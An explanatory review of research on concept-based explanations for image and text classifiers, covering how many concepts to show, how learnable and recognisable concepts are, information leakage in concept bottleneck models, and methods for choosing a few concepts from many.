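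People who saw explanations that were both filtered and grouped improved significantly more than those who saw the full explanations (p < 0.05, with 15 people in each group). They also improved more than people who saw no explanation. Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over full explanations for filtering or grouping alone.

Filtering alone comes closest to a test of showing fewer concepts, but it also changes which concepts people see. If it had helped, that could have been because the remaining concepts were more relevant. Grouping reduces the number of messages in a game where the AI acts many times in quick succession, so people may have struggled more with the pace of the explanations than with the length of each one. Groups of 15 participants are too small to show that filtering alone has no effect.

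The other game, Connect 4, had only five concepts that described useful moves or positions, such as blocking an opponent's win, and the researchers did not shorten the explanations. People who saw the concepts improved more than those who saw no explanation, those who saw only the AI's move, and those who saw each move's estimated value. In both games, though, the scoring rewarded much of what the concepts described, so the explanations partly told people how to score points. It is unclear how many more games they would have won.

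None of these experiments compared people's decisions when the same model's advice came with a short concept list and with a long one. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts throughout, and Furby and colleagues used 22 for skin lesions. Comparing their results would not show the effect of list length, because the two studies had different tasks, users and models, and the dermatology study had no group without concepts.

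The results with six concepts suggest that a short list is not enough to make people good at checking a model. People left two-thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts unchanged, even though there were only six to check and every relevant part of the bird was visible. Over a third of the people who could edit concepts never changed one. Some may not have recognised the features, while others may have seen no reason to change a concept when they already agreed with the label, and a shorter list would not solve either problem.

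## What makes a concept learnable, and for whom?

When Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended "learnable" concepts, they meant machine learnability, which is how well a model can learn to detect a concept. Advice to choose intuitive concepts is about human recognisability, which is how reliably a person can spot a concept.

A concept can be easy for people and hard for a machine, or the reverse. In tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues, "cup" and "sculpture" were among the hardest concepts for the machine, although most people recognise both at a glance. By contrast, some skin-lesion models detect a "blue-whitish veil", which most people have never heard of.

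### The machine test

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran labelled photographs through ResNet18, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and took the values from its second-to-last layer. For each concept, they trained a logistic regression to predict from these values whether the photograph contained it. They trained nothing new for the classes, because the models they wanted to explain already predicted those.

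They then needed a fair way to compare concepts with classes. A common measure is average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and average precision is the average of that share over the true examples, ranked from the detector's most confident to its least. But common things score higher than rare ones, because a detector has more chances to be right about them.

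Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, solved this by calculating precision as if everything were equally common:

$$P_N(c) = \frac{R(c)\cdot N}{R(c)\cdot N + F(c)}$$

Here $c$ is the confidence threshold, $R(c)$ is the share of true examples found at that threshold, and $F(c)$ is the number of false alarms. The constant $N$ replaces the actual number of true examples. Their data had 4,528 people and 244 cows. One detector had an average precision of 41.0% for people and 21.4% for cows. After normalisation the order reversed, with 21.4% for people and 31.1% for cows.

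Ramaswamy and colleagues set the base rate to 1 in 365 for the Broden concepts, because the scene model has 365 classes, and to 1 in 200 for the bird concepts, because there are 200 species. This makes the scores look very low. Suppose a concept appears in 1,000 of 3,650 photographs, and a detector finds 800 of them with 50 false alarms. The detector's ordinary precision is 800/850, or 94%. With $N = 3{,}650/365 = 10$, its normalised precision is 8/58, or 14%.

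| | Median for concepts | Median for classes | Random guessing (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| Bird concepts and species | 2.3% | 65.9% | 0.5% |

The typical concept was therefore much harder to learn than the typical class. But an explanation might use only the easier concepts, so Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined the five concepts with the largest weights in the explanation for each of ten randomly chosen scenes. In all ten, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. The table shows four of the scenes.

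| Scene | Concepts easier to learn than the scene | Concepts harder to learn than the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom (43.3%) | none | toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%), screen door (9.6%) |
| Art gallery (27.4%) | binder (42.6%) | drawing (10.8%), painting (10.5%), frame (2.5%), sculpture (0.7%) |
| Indoor store (20.4%) | shanties (72.5%) | patty (18.5%), bookcase (13.5%), shelf (4.2%), cup (1.3%) |
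| Water park (38.3%) | roller coaster (73.0%), hot tub (59.1%), playground (44.9%) | ride (38.0%), swimming pool (36.7%) |

### Can a class rest on concepts that are harder to learn?

An explanation of "bathroom" that lists a toilet and a shower suggests that the network first detects these objects and then uses them to classify the scene as a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this can't be right if toilets are harder for the network to learn than bathrooms. They call learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, since a network may be able to detect a concept without using it.

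This inference is too strong, because several weak clues can add up to good evidence. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a network has separate detectors for toilets, showers and bathtubs. Each responds in 60% of bathrooms and 5% of other scenes, and one scene in 365 is a bathroom. If only one detector's answer is known and it responds, the chance of a bathroom rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If all three respond, and their errors are independent, the odds are:

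$$\frac{1}{364}\times\left(\frac{0.60}{0.05}\right)^3 \approx 4.7 \text{ to } 1$$

The chance is about 83%, even though each detector is unreliable by itself. Real detectors would share some of their errors, which would weaken the effect but not remove it.

Noisy labels could also make a concept look harder than it is. Suppose a concept appears in 120 of 3,650 photographs, but the annotators marked it in only 100. Even a perfect detector would appear to raise 20 false alarms. If these were spread evenly through its ranking, its ordinary average precision would be 83%, but its normalised score would be only 33%, which is below the median for scenes. Annotators can easily miss small objects such as cups, which may explain some of the lowest scores. Scene labels can be wrong too, but each photograph needs only one.

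Another objection is that the concepts had a weaker detector than the classes. The class scores came from networks trained for those classes, while the concept scores came from a linear classifier that used one layer of a network trained for something else. Ramaswamy and colleagues partly answered this by trying features from a network trained on scenes, which made no significant difference, but the classifier was still linear and still used only one layer.

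Whether a test finds a concept can depend on which layer it examines. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. If image networks behave similarly, a test on the second-to-last layer could miss concepts that the network used in earlier layers.

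The bird concepts look almost unlearnable at 2.3%, yet the CBMs that Koh and colleagues trained got about 97% of their concept values right. Much of this gap comes from the difference between the two measures. If 200 of 1,000 photographs contain a concept, a detector that misses 15 of them and raises 15 false alarms is right 97% of the time, but its normalised precision at that threshold, with $N = 5$, is only 24%. The CBMs' 97% may also overstate how well they detect individual concepts, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels. A network that recognises the species could infer the concepts from it without detecting each one.

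A network might also use only part of a concept. The label "toilet" covers toilets in shops and toilets half hidden behind a door, but a bathroom classifier only needs to respond to toilets as they usually look in bathrooms. The classifier would score badly on the whole concept while still relying on toilets. The explanation would be inaccurate, but only because the label is too broad.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are more learnable than the class. Among the five main concepts in each explanation, this rule would keep only "binder" for the art gallery, only "shanties" for the indoor store, and none for the bathroom. These explanations would be short and learnable, but they would give a reader very little information. A looser rule makes more sense. "Sculpture", at 0.7%, is only slightly above chance, so an explanation that gives it a large weight deserves suspicion.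 "Toilet", at 39.9%, is only 3.4 points below "bathroom", so there is no good reason to drop it.

The argument also applies mainly to explanations fitted to a finished model. A CBM's label depends on its concept values, however hard the concepts were to learn. But a CBM will get hard concepts wrong more often, so users will see more false detections.

### Which concepts do people recognise?

People also missed many concepts in the user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, but the study did not compare those misses with the machine's scores, so it can't show whether people missed the same concepts on which the machine scored poorly.

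Concepts are harder to recognize when a method discovers them itself, because they come as unnamed groups of similar image regions. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) compared three such methods. Their own method, HU-MCD, first cuts photographs into objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines drawn by people. It then groups the pieces that the network represents similarly.

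In an online study, 41 people saw photographs with one region highlighted, along with five concepts from the same class, each shown as a group of example images. They chose which group the region belonged to. They also marked the concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| Method | Regions matched to the right concept | Concepts people could recognise | Concepts recognised and given a unique description |
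|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

People said they recognised half of MCD's concepts, but they matched regions to the right concept less than a third of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues found that many of its concepts for a class looked alike, so people could recognise each one without being able to tell them apart. A designer who tests concepts one at a time would miss this. Even with HU-MCD, people failed to recognise about a third of the concepts, though these were animals and vehicles most people know well.

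The same difficulty arises with text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge concepts during training in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. One model describes a concept from examples, and another uses the description to highlight matching words in new texts. If the highlighted words differ from those the classifier responds to, training adjusts the concept.

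Every method in their experiments had 20 concepts, so differences in clarity did not come from the size of the concept set. To test clarity, they showed people four texts and asked which one did not belong. They also tested forward simulation, with explanations of the model's outputs. These are the results for beer reviews.

| Method | Found the odd one out | Predicted the model's output |
|---|---|---|
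| No explanation | – | 80.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 48.3% | 83.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% |
| ECO-Concept (Sun and colleagues) | 75.0% | 98.3% |

The method with the clearest concepts also did best at forward simulation, but clarity and simulation performance were only loosely related. ProtoTEx's concepts were hardly clearer than Concept-Shap's, yet people predicted the model's output almost 12 points better with them. Some other difference between the methods may have mattered more than clarity. Sun and colleagues also did not test whether people made better decisions about the reviews themselves.

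A concept's breadth can also affect whether people recognise it and whether it helps them. "Bathroom fixture" is easy to spot but covers both sinks and toilets, while "chrome flush handle" is more specific but easy to miss. In crowdsourced experiments, people estimated a model's predictions better when explanations balanced coarse and fine detail. This suggests that merging too many concepts to shorten a list can make explanations less helpful, although these experiments also measured forward simulation.

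### Do people notice what a concept includes?

A person may recognise everything in a concept's example images and still misjudge what the model has learned from them. If all the images for "person near the tracks" show the same stretch of railway, the model may rely on the scenery as well as the person.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people object to this. Fifty-nine participants judged a simulated AI that classified photographs of railway trespassers as dangerous or not dangerous. After each decision, they saw five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Each participant did this 128 times.

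The five images could match the original in the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, their action and the background. The AI used the features that stayed the same across all five images and ignored those that varied. The background had no bearing on the danger, so a good AI should have ignored it.

| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
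| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People gave higher ratings when the AI used the three relevant features, but they did not mark it down for using the background. Varying the background had no significant effect on ratings overall. Only five of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, while fourteen rated it at least five points higher when the background stayed the same. When distance varied, people on average preferred the background to stay the same, so they gave the AI some credit for relying on an irrelevant feature.

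An instruction video had warned these participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Müller and Klausing did not ask them what the AI was using, so they may have noticed the repeated background and decided that it didn't matter. Müller and Klausing suggest that people judged whether the features shown were relevant to danger rather than what the AI had learned. Either way, these participants would probably not have warned anyone that the AI might fail at a different station.

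The images had no concept names, and it is unclear whether names would have helped. With a name such as "person near the tracks", people would know what to look for, but they could also be less likely to notice the background.

### Can people learn unfamiliar concepts?

If a useful concept is unfamiliar, a designer can try to explain it instead of removing it. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this approach with 280 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about skin cancer. Participants classified 14 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about ten of them.

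The AI was a CBM with eight medical concepts, including "blue-whitish veil" and two types of "streaks". Everyone except the advice-only group saw an example picture of each concept. The simplest explanation gave only the strength of the evidence, such as "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence". In a fuller one, people read that these streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence suggests a benign lesion. Some people also got an analogy, either automatically or on request, for example that a beak is a definite sign of a bird.

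| Shown with the AI's advice | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI when they were wrong and it was right | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 53% | 32% |
| Concepts and strength of evidence | 64% | 49% | 48% |
| What each concept indicates | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| The same, with an analogy | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| The same, with an analogy on request | 63% | 58% | 43% |

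Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the AI's 71%. People who learned what each concept indicates were significantly more likely to accept correct advice than those with no explanation, the simplest explanation or an automatic analogy. But they were no better than the other groups at resisting wrong advice. Analogies brought no measurable benefit, and every kind of explanation made the task more mentally demanding than the advice alone.

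After the 14 cases, He and colleagues asked the groups with explanations which concepts were associated with malignant lesions and which with benign ones. Average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant difference between groups. Five of the concepts indicated malignancy and three indicated benign lesions, so someone who ticked every concept for both questions would have scored 0.69. Someone who ticked half of them at random would have scored about 0.5. Participants had apparently learned very little about what the concepts mean.

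Many participants relied on how the lesion looked. One labelled an image malignant if it made them feel uncomfortable. Only 4% of people initially classified one harmless lesion correctly, and 37% did after the AI correctly called it benign. To use a concept, people may have to set aside a strong first impression, and knowing the concept's name and seeing one picture of it are probably not enough for that.

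People with more background knowledge may be able to learn concepts that no human teacher knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, and selected ones that were new and seemed teachable. They presented each concept as a set of chess puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, instead of naming it.

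Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on puzzles of this kind before and after a learning phase, and report that all four improved. The result is encouraging, but the study is small and preliminary, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The study measured whether the players found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could tell when an AI was wrong.

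The grandmasters studied worked solutions and could connect each new idea to thousands of positions they already knew. The participants in the skin-lesion study saw only one picture of each concept and had almost nothing to connect it to. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the grandmasters' success was due to the teaching. But the comparison suggests that learnability depends on the person and the training as well as on the concept. A dermatology trainee who will see thousands of lesions has good reason to spend an afternoon learning what a blue-whitish veil looks like, while someone checking a single mole needs concepts they can already recognise.

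## What is lost when concepts are left out?

Dropping concepts that a reader can't recognise makes an explanation easier to follow, but the label may depend on some of them. If a bird model loses "striped chest" and nothing else on its list separates two species, it can't reliably tell them apart unless information about stripes reaches the label some other way.

A concept set is complete if, once you know the true value of every concept, the photograph gives no further information about the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept sets are rarely complete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property that will matter.

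An incomplete concept set can make a model much less accurate. In an experiment on the CUB bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 7 of the 28 attribute groups at random, which left 22 of the 112 concepts. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) whose second step was trained only on true concept values identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed activations identified 73.3%.

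Choosing the concepts carefully would probably have reduced accuracy less than choosing them at random. Barker and colleagues' model reached its best accuracy on the same birds with only six of the 28 groups, so which concepts a designer drops may matter more than how many.

### How a concept score can carry hidden information

Information leakage, where the concept scores contain more information about the label than the concept names express, can happen even in a tiny model. Suppose a CBM has to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using only the concept "brown wings". Both species have brown wings, so the model should do no better than guessing.

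But the score is a number between 0 and 1, and training favours any score that leads to the right label. The model could learn to give Savannah sparrows 0.95 and Le Conte's sparrows 0.85, based on their chests. The second step then only has to compute 20 × (score − 0.9) and answer "Savannah" if the result is positive.

| Bird | Score | What the user sees | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah | 0.95 | Brown wings: yes | +1 | Savannah |
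| Le Conte's | 0.85 | Brown wings: yes | −1 | Le Conte's |
| Le Conte's, after the user sets the score to 1 | 1.00 | Brown wings: yes | +2 | Savannah (wrong) |

The model labels every bird correctly but gives the same explanation for both species. The last row shows how leakage can spoil an intervention. The user was right that the wings are brown, but setting the score to 1 erased the hidden information about the chest.

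Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose measuring leakage as:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $c$ the true concept values and $\hat{c}$ the model's scores. $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the label once you know the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty once you also know the scores. If the two sparrows are equally common, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the model leaks one bit, which is enough to identify the species.

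### Why random concepts can work

Srivastava and colleagues proved that a model's concepts do not need to be sensible if there are enough of them. Their proof covers a common design in which both the concept layer and the final layer are weighted sums.

Suppose a network describes each photograph with two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Someone builds two "concepts" with arbitrary weights, $c_1 = 2z_1 + z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 + z_2$, and names them "striped chest" and "white throat". The final layer can recover the original numbers, because $c_1 - c_2 = z_1$ and $2c_2 - c_1 = z_2$. It can therefore reproduce any classifier that uses a weighted sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$, whatever the concepts are called.

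For $k$ random concepts and a network with $d$ features, the average squared error in reproducing such a classifier is at most:

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{if } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0 \quad \text{if } k\ge d$$

where $w$ is the classifier's weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. In an experiment on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, an untrained concept layer came close to the best achievable accuracy when the final layer could use many concepts.

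In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in models with trained concept layers. A purely linear CBM classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet when its concepts were random strings of letters, and it did equally well with terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues recommend putting a non-linear step inside the concept layer so that the two layers no longer reduce to one weighted sum. The layer's scores can still contain hidden information, however, as in the sparrow example.

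If a model can be accurate with meaningless concepts, its accuracy is no evidence that the named concepts explain its predictions. This is a reason, unrelated to human memory, to limit the number of concepts. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compared models at a small number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class.

| Concept layer | Birds, NEC of 5 | Birds, average for NEC of 5 to 30 | ImageNet, NEC of 5 | ImageNet, average for NEC of 5 to 30 |
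|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |
| Label-free CBM (an earlier model) | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM (Srivastava and colleagues) | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

On ImageNet, the limit works as intended, because random concepts do much worse than real ones at an NEC of 5. It works less well on birds, where random concepts still reach 68.9% accuracy, 15 points higher than Label-free CBM with its real concepts. Limiting a model to five concepts per class evidently doesn't guarantee that its accuracy depends on what the concepts mean.

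Using fewer concepts may sometimes increase leakage. In synthetic data, Makonnen and colleagues generally estimated more leakage with 50 concepts than with 200, and they suggest that a narrow bottleneck increases the potential for leakage. They generated the concept scores from a formula instead of training a model, so the result may not carry over to real CBMs. But it fits the sparrow example, where leakage helped only because the list left out the chest. A short list has fewer scores that could carry extra information, but it also leaves out more information the model could use.

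### Counting concepts per class or per decision

The table shows a made-up model for three fruits. Its last two columns show how much each concept contributes to the "pineapple" score (the concept's score times its weight) in two photographs.

| Concept | Pineapple weight | Banana weight | Lemon weight | Pineapple in a field | Pineapple slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leafy crown | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
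| Spiky skin | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Yellow rings | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Stringy flesh | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Curved shape | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dimpled peel | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The three classes have four, one and one non-zero weights, so the NEC is (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2. A concept needs at least one non-zero weight to have any effect, so a three-class model with an NEC of 2 can use at most six concepts, as this one does. At an NEC of 5, the limit is 15 concepts for three classes, which is the cap De Santis and colleagues objected to, and only five for a yes/no task with a single output.

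Their count per decision, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), has no such cap. For one photograph and one class, let $u_k$ be the size of concept $k$'s contribution, ignoring its sign, and let $u_{(1)}, u_{(2)}, \dots$ be the same values from largest to smallest. The count is the smallest $\kappa$ for which:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

where $K$ is the number of concepts in the model and $\tau$ is usually 0.95. NCC is the average of this count over all photographs and classes.

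For the pineapple in a field, the crown and skin contribute 4.0 of the total 4.1, or 98%, so the count is 2. For the slices, the rings and flesh contribute 3.5 of 3.6, so the count is again 2. The model can therefore have four concepts for pineapples and still explain each photograph with two. Under NCC, a designer can add concepts for unusual cases without making the typical explanation longer.

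The 5% that NCC ignores can determine the prediction when two classes have similar scores. If "lemon" had scored 4.05 for the photograph of the field, the 0.1 from "yellow rings" would have decided the outcome, but a list of the two main concepts would omit it. NCC is also an average, so a model with an NCC of 5 may need 20 concepts for a difficult photograph, which is where a user's check is likely to matter most.

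Both measures limit what the model itself uses, which is safer than hiding part of a long explanation. Keeping only the five largest weights per species changed 49% of one earlier model's predictions, but only 0.12% of predictions from the model that Srivastava and colleagues trained at an NEC of 5.

### How much accuracy does a small number cost?

In March 2026, De Santis and colleagues reported the following results for the CBM they built from a trained network's own concepts.

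| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no concepts | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Their CBM, NCC of 5 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Their CBM, average for NCC of 5 to 30 | 74.2% | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| Label-free CBM, NCC of 5 | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

A model using about five concepts per decision loses 3 points on birds, 4 on ImageNet and almost 7 on skin lesions. The loss was far larger with the earlier Label-free CBM.

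They left the original VLG-CBM out of this comparison because they found that it leaks heavily. Its training data marked a concept as present only in photographs of species that a language model had linked to that concept, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the species. When random words replaced the concepts, VLG-CBM needed only one or two of them per prediction to come close to the original network's accuracy on birds. A one-concept explanation can therefore be uninformative if the concept is the species under another name. When De Santis and colleagues had every concept checked in every photograph, VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds fell to 69.1% at an NCC of 5.

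They also ran the random-word test on their own model. Real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. So for this model and these birds, the concept names stop making a measurable difference to accuracy at around ten concepts per decision.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) works in the other direction, adding concepts until a model is accurate enough. It starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns extracted from a network. In each round, it finds the inputs where the current CBM differs most from an unrestricted "teacher" model and adds the pattern that best explains the difference. It stops when the CBM roughly matches the teacher or no longer improves.

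| Task | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy compared with the teacher | Concepts selected if each is only on or off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points | 90 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 points | 89 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 points | 79 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 points | 141 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 points | 335 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 points | 465 |

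The number of classes is a poor guide to the number of concepts a model needs. The flower model needs fewer than two concepts per species, while the skin-lesion model needs 64 per diagnosis. Stammer and colleagues attribute the higher number to a difficult task and an unreliable teacher. The number also depends on the method. De Santis and colleagues used only 73 concepts for seven kinds of skin lesion, but lost more accuracy.

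These counts are not minimums, because adding one concept at a time can miss a smaller set that works equally well. Much of the accuracy also comes from the first concepts. For everyday objects, dogs, and the mix of animals and machines, 27 or fewer concepts reached 90% of the model's final accuracy, while skin lesions required 135.

The last column of the table is relevant to leakage because it shows that, for everyday objects and dogs, the model needs well over twice as many concepts if it can use only their presence or absence, not their strength. Graded scores carry useful information, and some of it is legitimate, since a strongly striped chest may be better evidence than a faintly striped one. But a user who sees only "striped chest: yes" gets less information than the model used, so a compact model with graded scores may be harder to check than its number of concepts suggests.

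All these figures are vocabulary sizes, and a single prediction can use far fewer concepts. Stammer and colleagues trained the final model to work with any number of concepts from the start of its list, so it can stop as soon as it is confident. In their examples, it needed two concepts to become 90% confident that a photograph showed a gorilla, and three for a boxer dog. For a polar bear, it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. A limit of five displayed concepts would have left out nothing for the gorilla but nine of the 14 concepts for the polar bear. Confidence is an imperfect guide to how many concepts to show, though, because the model would also stop early when it is confident but wrong.

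Stammer and colleagues did not test whether people could use these explanations, and they warn that their method copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher identifies a dog's breed from the grass in the background, the selected concepts will probably include grass.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks it is a mistake to try to remove all leakage. When the concepts are incomplete, a model needs other information to predict the label accurately. The designer should therefore keep that information out of the numbers that users edit. The sparrow model could store information about the chest in a second, unnamed number, and setting "brown wings" to 1 would then do no harm.

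The paper calls this benign leakage and sets two conditions for it. The unnamed part must hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and whatever a concept adds to the prediction must be in the part that an intervention changes.

Adding unnamed activations is not enough by itself, because the final layer may come to rely on them and ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a training penalty that grows with the label errors that remain when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. When a simulated user corrected its concepts, the bird model with 500 unnamed activations became much more accurate if it had been trained with this penalty, but did not improve otherwise. The model trained with the penalty detected concepts about as well as the CBM with minimal leakage.

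Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in these two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two minimal-leakage CBMs that differed only in their random starting point. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the other.

However, that comparison could easily miss the leakage. A contribution depends on the activation as well as the weight, and unnamed activations can be large. Even if each one is small, 500 of them together can outweigh five concepts. The leaky model is 26 points more accurate with the same concepts and nearly the same concept detection, so most of the gain must come from activations that a user cannot read.

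Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage explains its predictions with the same incomplete concepts and makes many more mistakes. This argument is strong if people mostly accept the AI's answer, as they often do, because the more accurate model will lead to better decisions. It is weaker if people are supposed to catch the AI's errors, because the unnamed activations may produce a wrong label that fits the concepts on the screen, and correcting those concepts may not change the label. The experiments can't settle this, because every simulated correction used the true concept value.

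The benefit also depends on the model's design. In a test with only 9 of 85 animal attributes, some models stored the leaked information in the concept scores themselves, and these models became less accurate as the simulated user corrected the scores.

### When is an explanation too simple for its readers?

Leaving information out of an explanation can also affect what people believe about a system. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and asked them why the system had picked each song. The explanations varied in how truthfully they described the system ("soundness") and how much of it they covered ("completeness").

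The recommender used 100 decision trees based on features such as tempo, energy and loudness. The most truthful explanation showed a sample of these trees, the middle version showed one tree that approximated them all, and the least truthful gave a single feature as the reason. More complete explanations also showed the system's confidence, a flow chart of the whole process and more of the listeners whose tastes the system had used to choose artists.

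| Soundness | Completeness | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly low scores for understanding |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores for understanding, and more perceived effort for less benefit |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding and the best balance of benefit and effort, but the three lowest trust ratings |

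People with the fullest explanation understood the system best, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to overload people and the middle explanation to work best. The detail did have a drawback, because people with the real trees spent much of their time on them and looked at the flow chart about half as often as people with the single-feature version.

With only four or five people per group, these results are suggestive at best. The study measured understanding and trust, not whether people made better decisions. Making an explanation more "complete" mostly meant adding other kinds of information rather than more concepts. The closest equivalent to a very short concept list is the single-feature explanation, which Kulesza and colleagues classed as unsound. People found it worth the effort but did not believe it. One participant could not understand why it repeatedly included loudness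 but never energy.

Every participant also assumed at some point that the system used something other than its listed features, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of the features it could use. Someone who reads a list of five concepts beside a photograph of a sparrow could just as easily assume that the model also used the bird's size or the shape of its beak.

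## How can a few concepts be chosen from many?

A bird classifier can have a large vocabulary of concepts and still show the reader only six for each photograph. One way is to run the full model and show the six concepts that contribute most, but the hidden concepts can still change the label. Barker and colleagues instead built a selective concept model, which predicts from the chosen concepts alone and lets the user choose different ones without retraining.

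### Training on random selections

As in any CBM, the first step detects the concepts. The second step has to work with any selection a user might make, so it trains on random selections. For each batch of training data, the program sets how many concepts to keep, chooses that many at random and sets the rest to zero.

A zero is ambiguous, because it could also mean that the bird lacks the feature. The program therefore appends a mask, a list of ones and zeros that records which concepts are in use. Suppose the detector finds a striped chest and a white throat but no warm-coloured eyebrow, and the selection leaves out the throat. The network then receives:

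$$(1,\ 0,\ 0,\ \ 1,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The first three numbers are the concept values and the last three are the mask. The throat has a 0 in the mask, so its value is unknown. The eyebrow has a 1 in the mask, so its value of 0 means the detector found no warm colour there.

A user could also exclude a concept on principle, such as a person's sex in a face-recognition model. Barker and colleagues warn that correlated concepts may still carry the excluded information. For example, a beard can indicate a person's sex.

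### Choosing by mutual information

There are 376,740 ways to choose six concepts from 28, too many to try for every photograph. The model therefore uses a greedy method, which changes the selection by one concept at a time and never reconsiders. It aims for the selection with the most mutual information, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)$$

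Here $Y$ is the label, $C$ is the set of selected concepts, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. For example, with four equally common species, the uncertainty starts at two bits.

| Species | Yellow belly | Yellow wings | Hooked bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | no | no |
| D | no | no | no |

The belly and the wings each split the species into two pairs, which gives one bit of information. The bill only separates species A from the others, which gives 0.81 bits. Scoring each concept separately and taking the best two would select the belly and the wings, but together they still give only one bit because they split the species the same way.

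The greedy method starts with the belly, though the wings would do equally well. Adding the wings next would leave the total at 1 bit, while adding the bill would raise it to 1.5, so the method adds the bill. A reader who knows the belly and the bill can name the species 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the belly and the wings.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a cheaper score, which takes a concept's own information about the label and subtracts its average overlap with the concepts already on the list $S$:

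$$\text{score}(c) = I(c;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} I(c;s)$$

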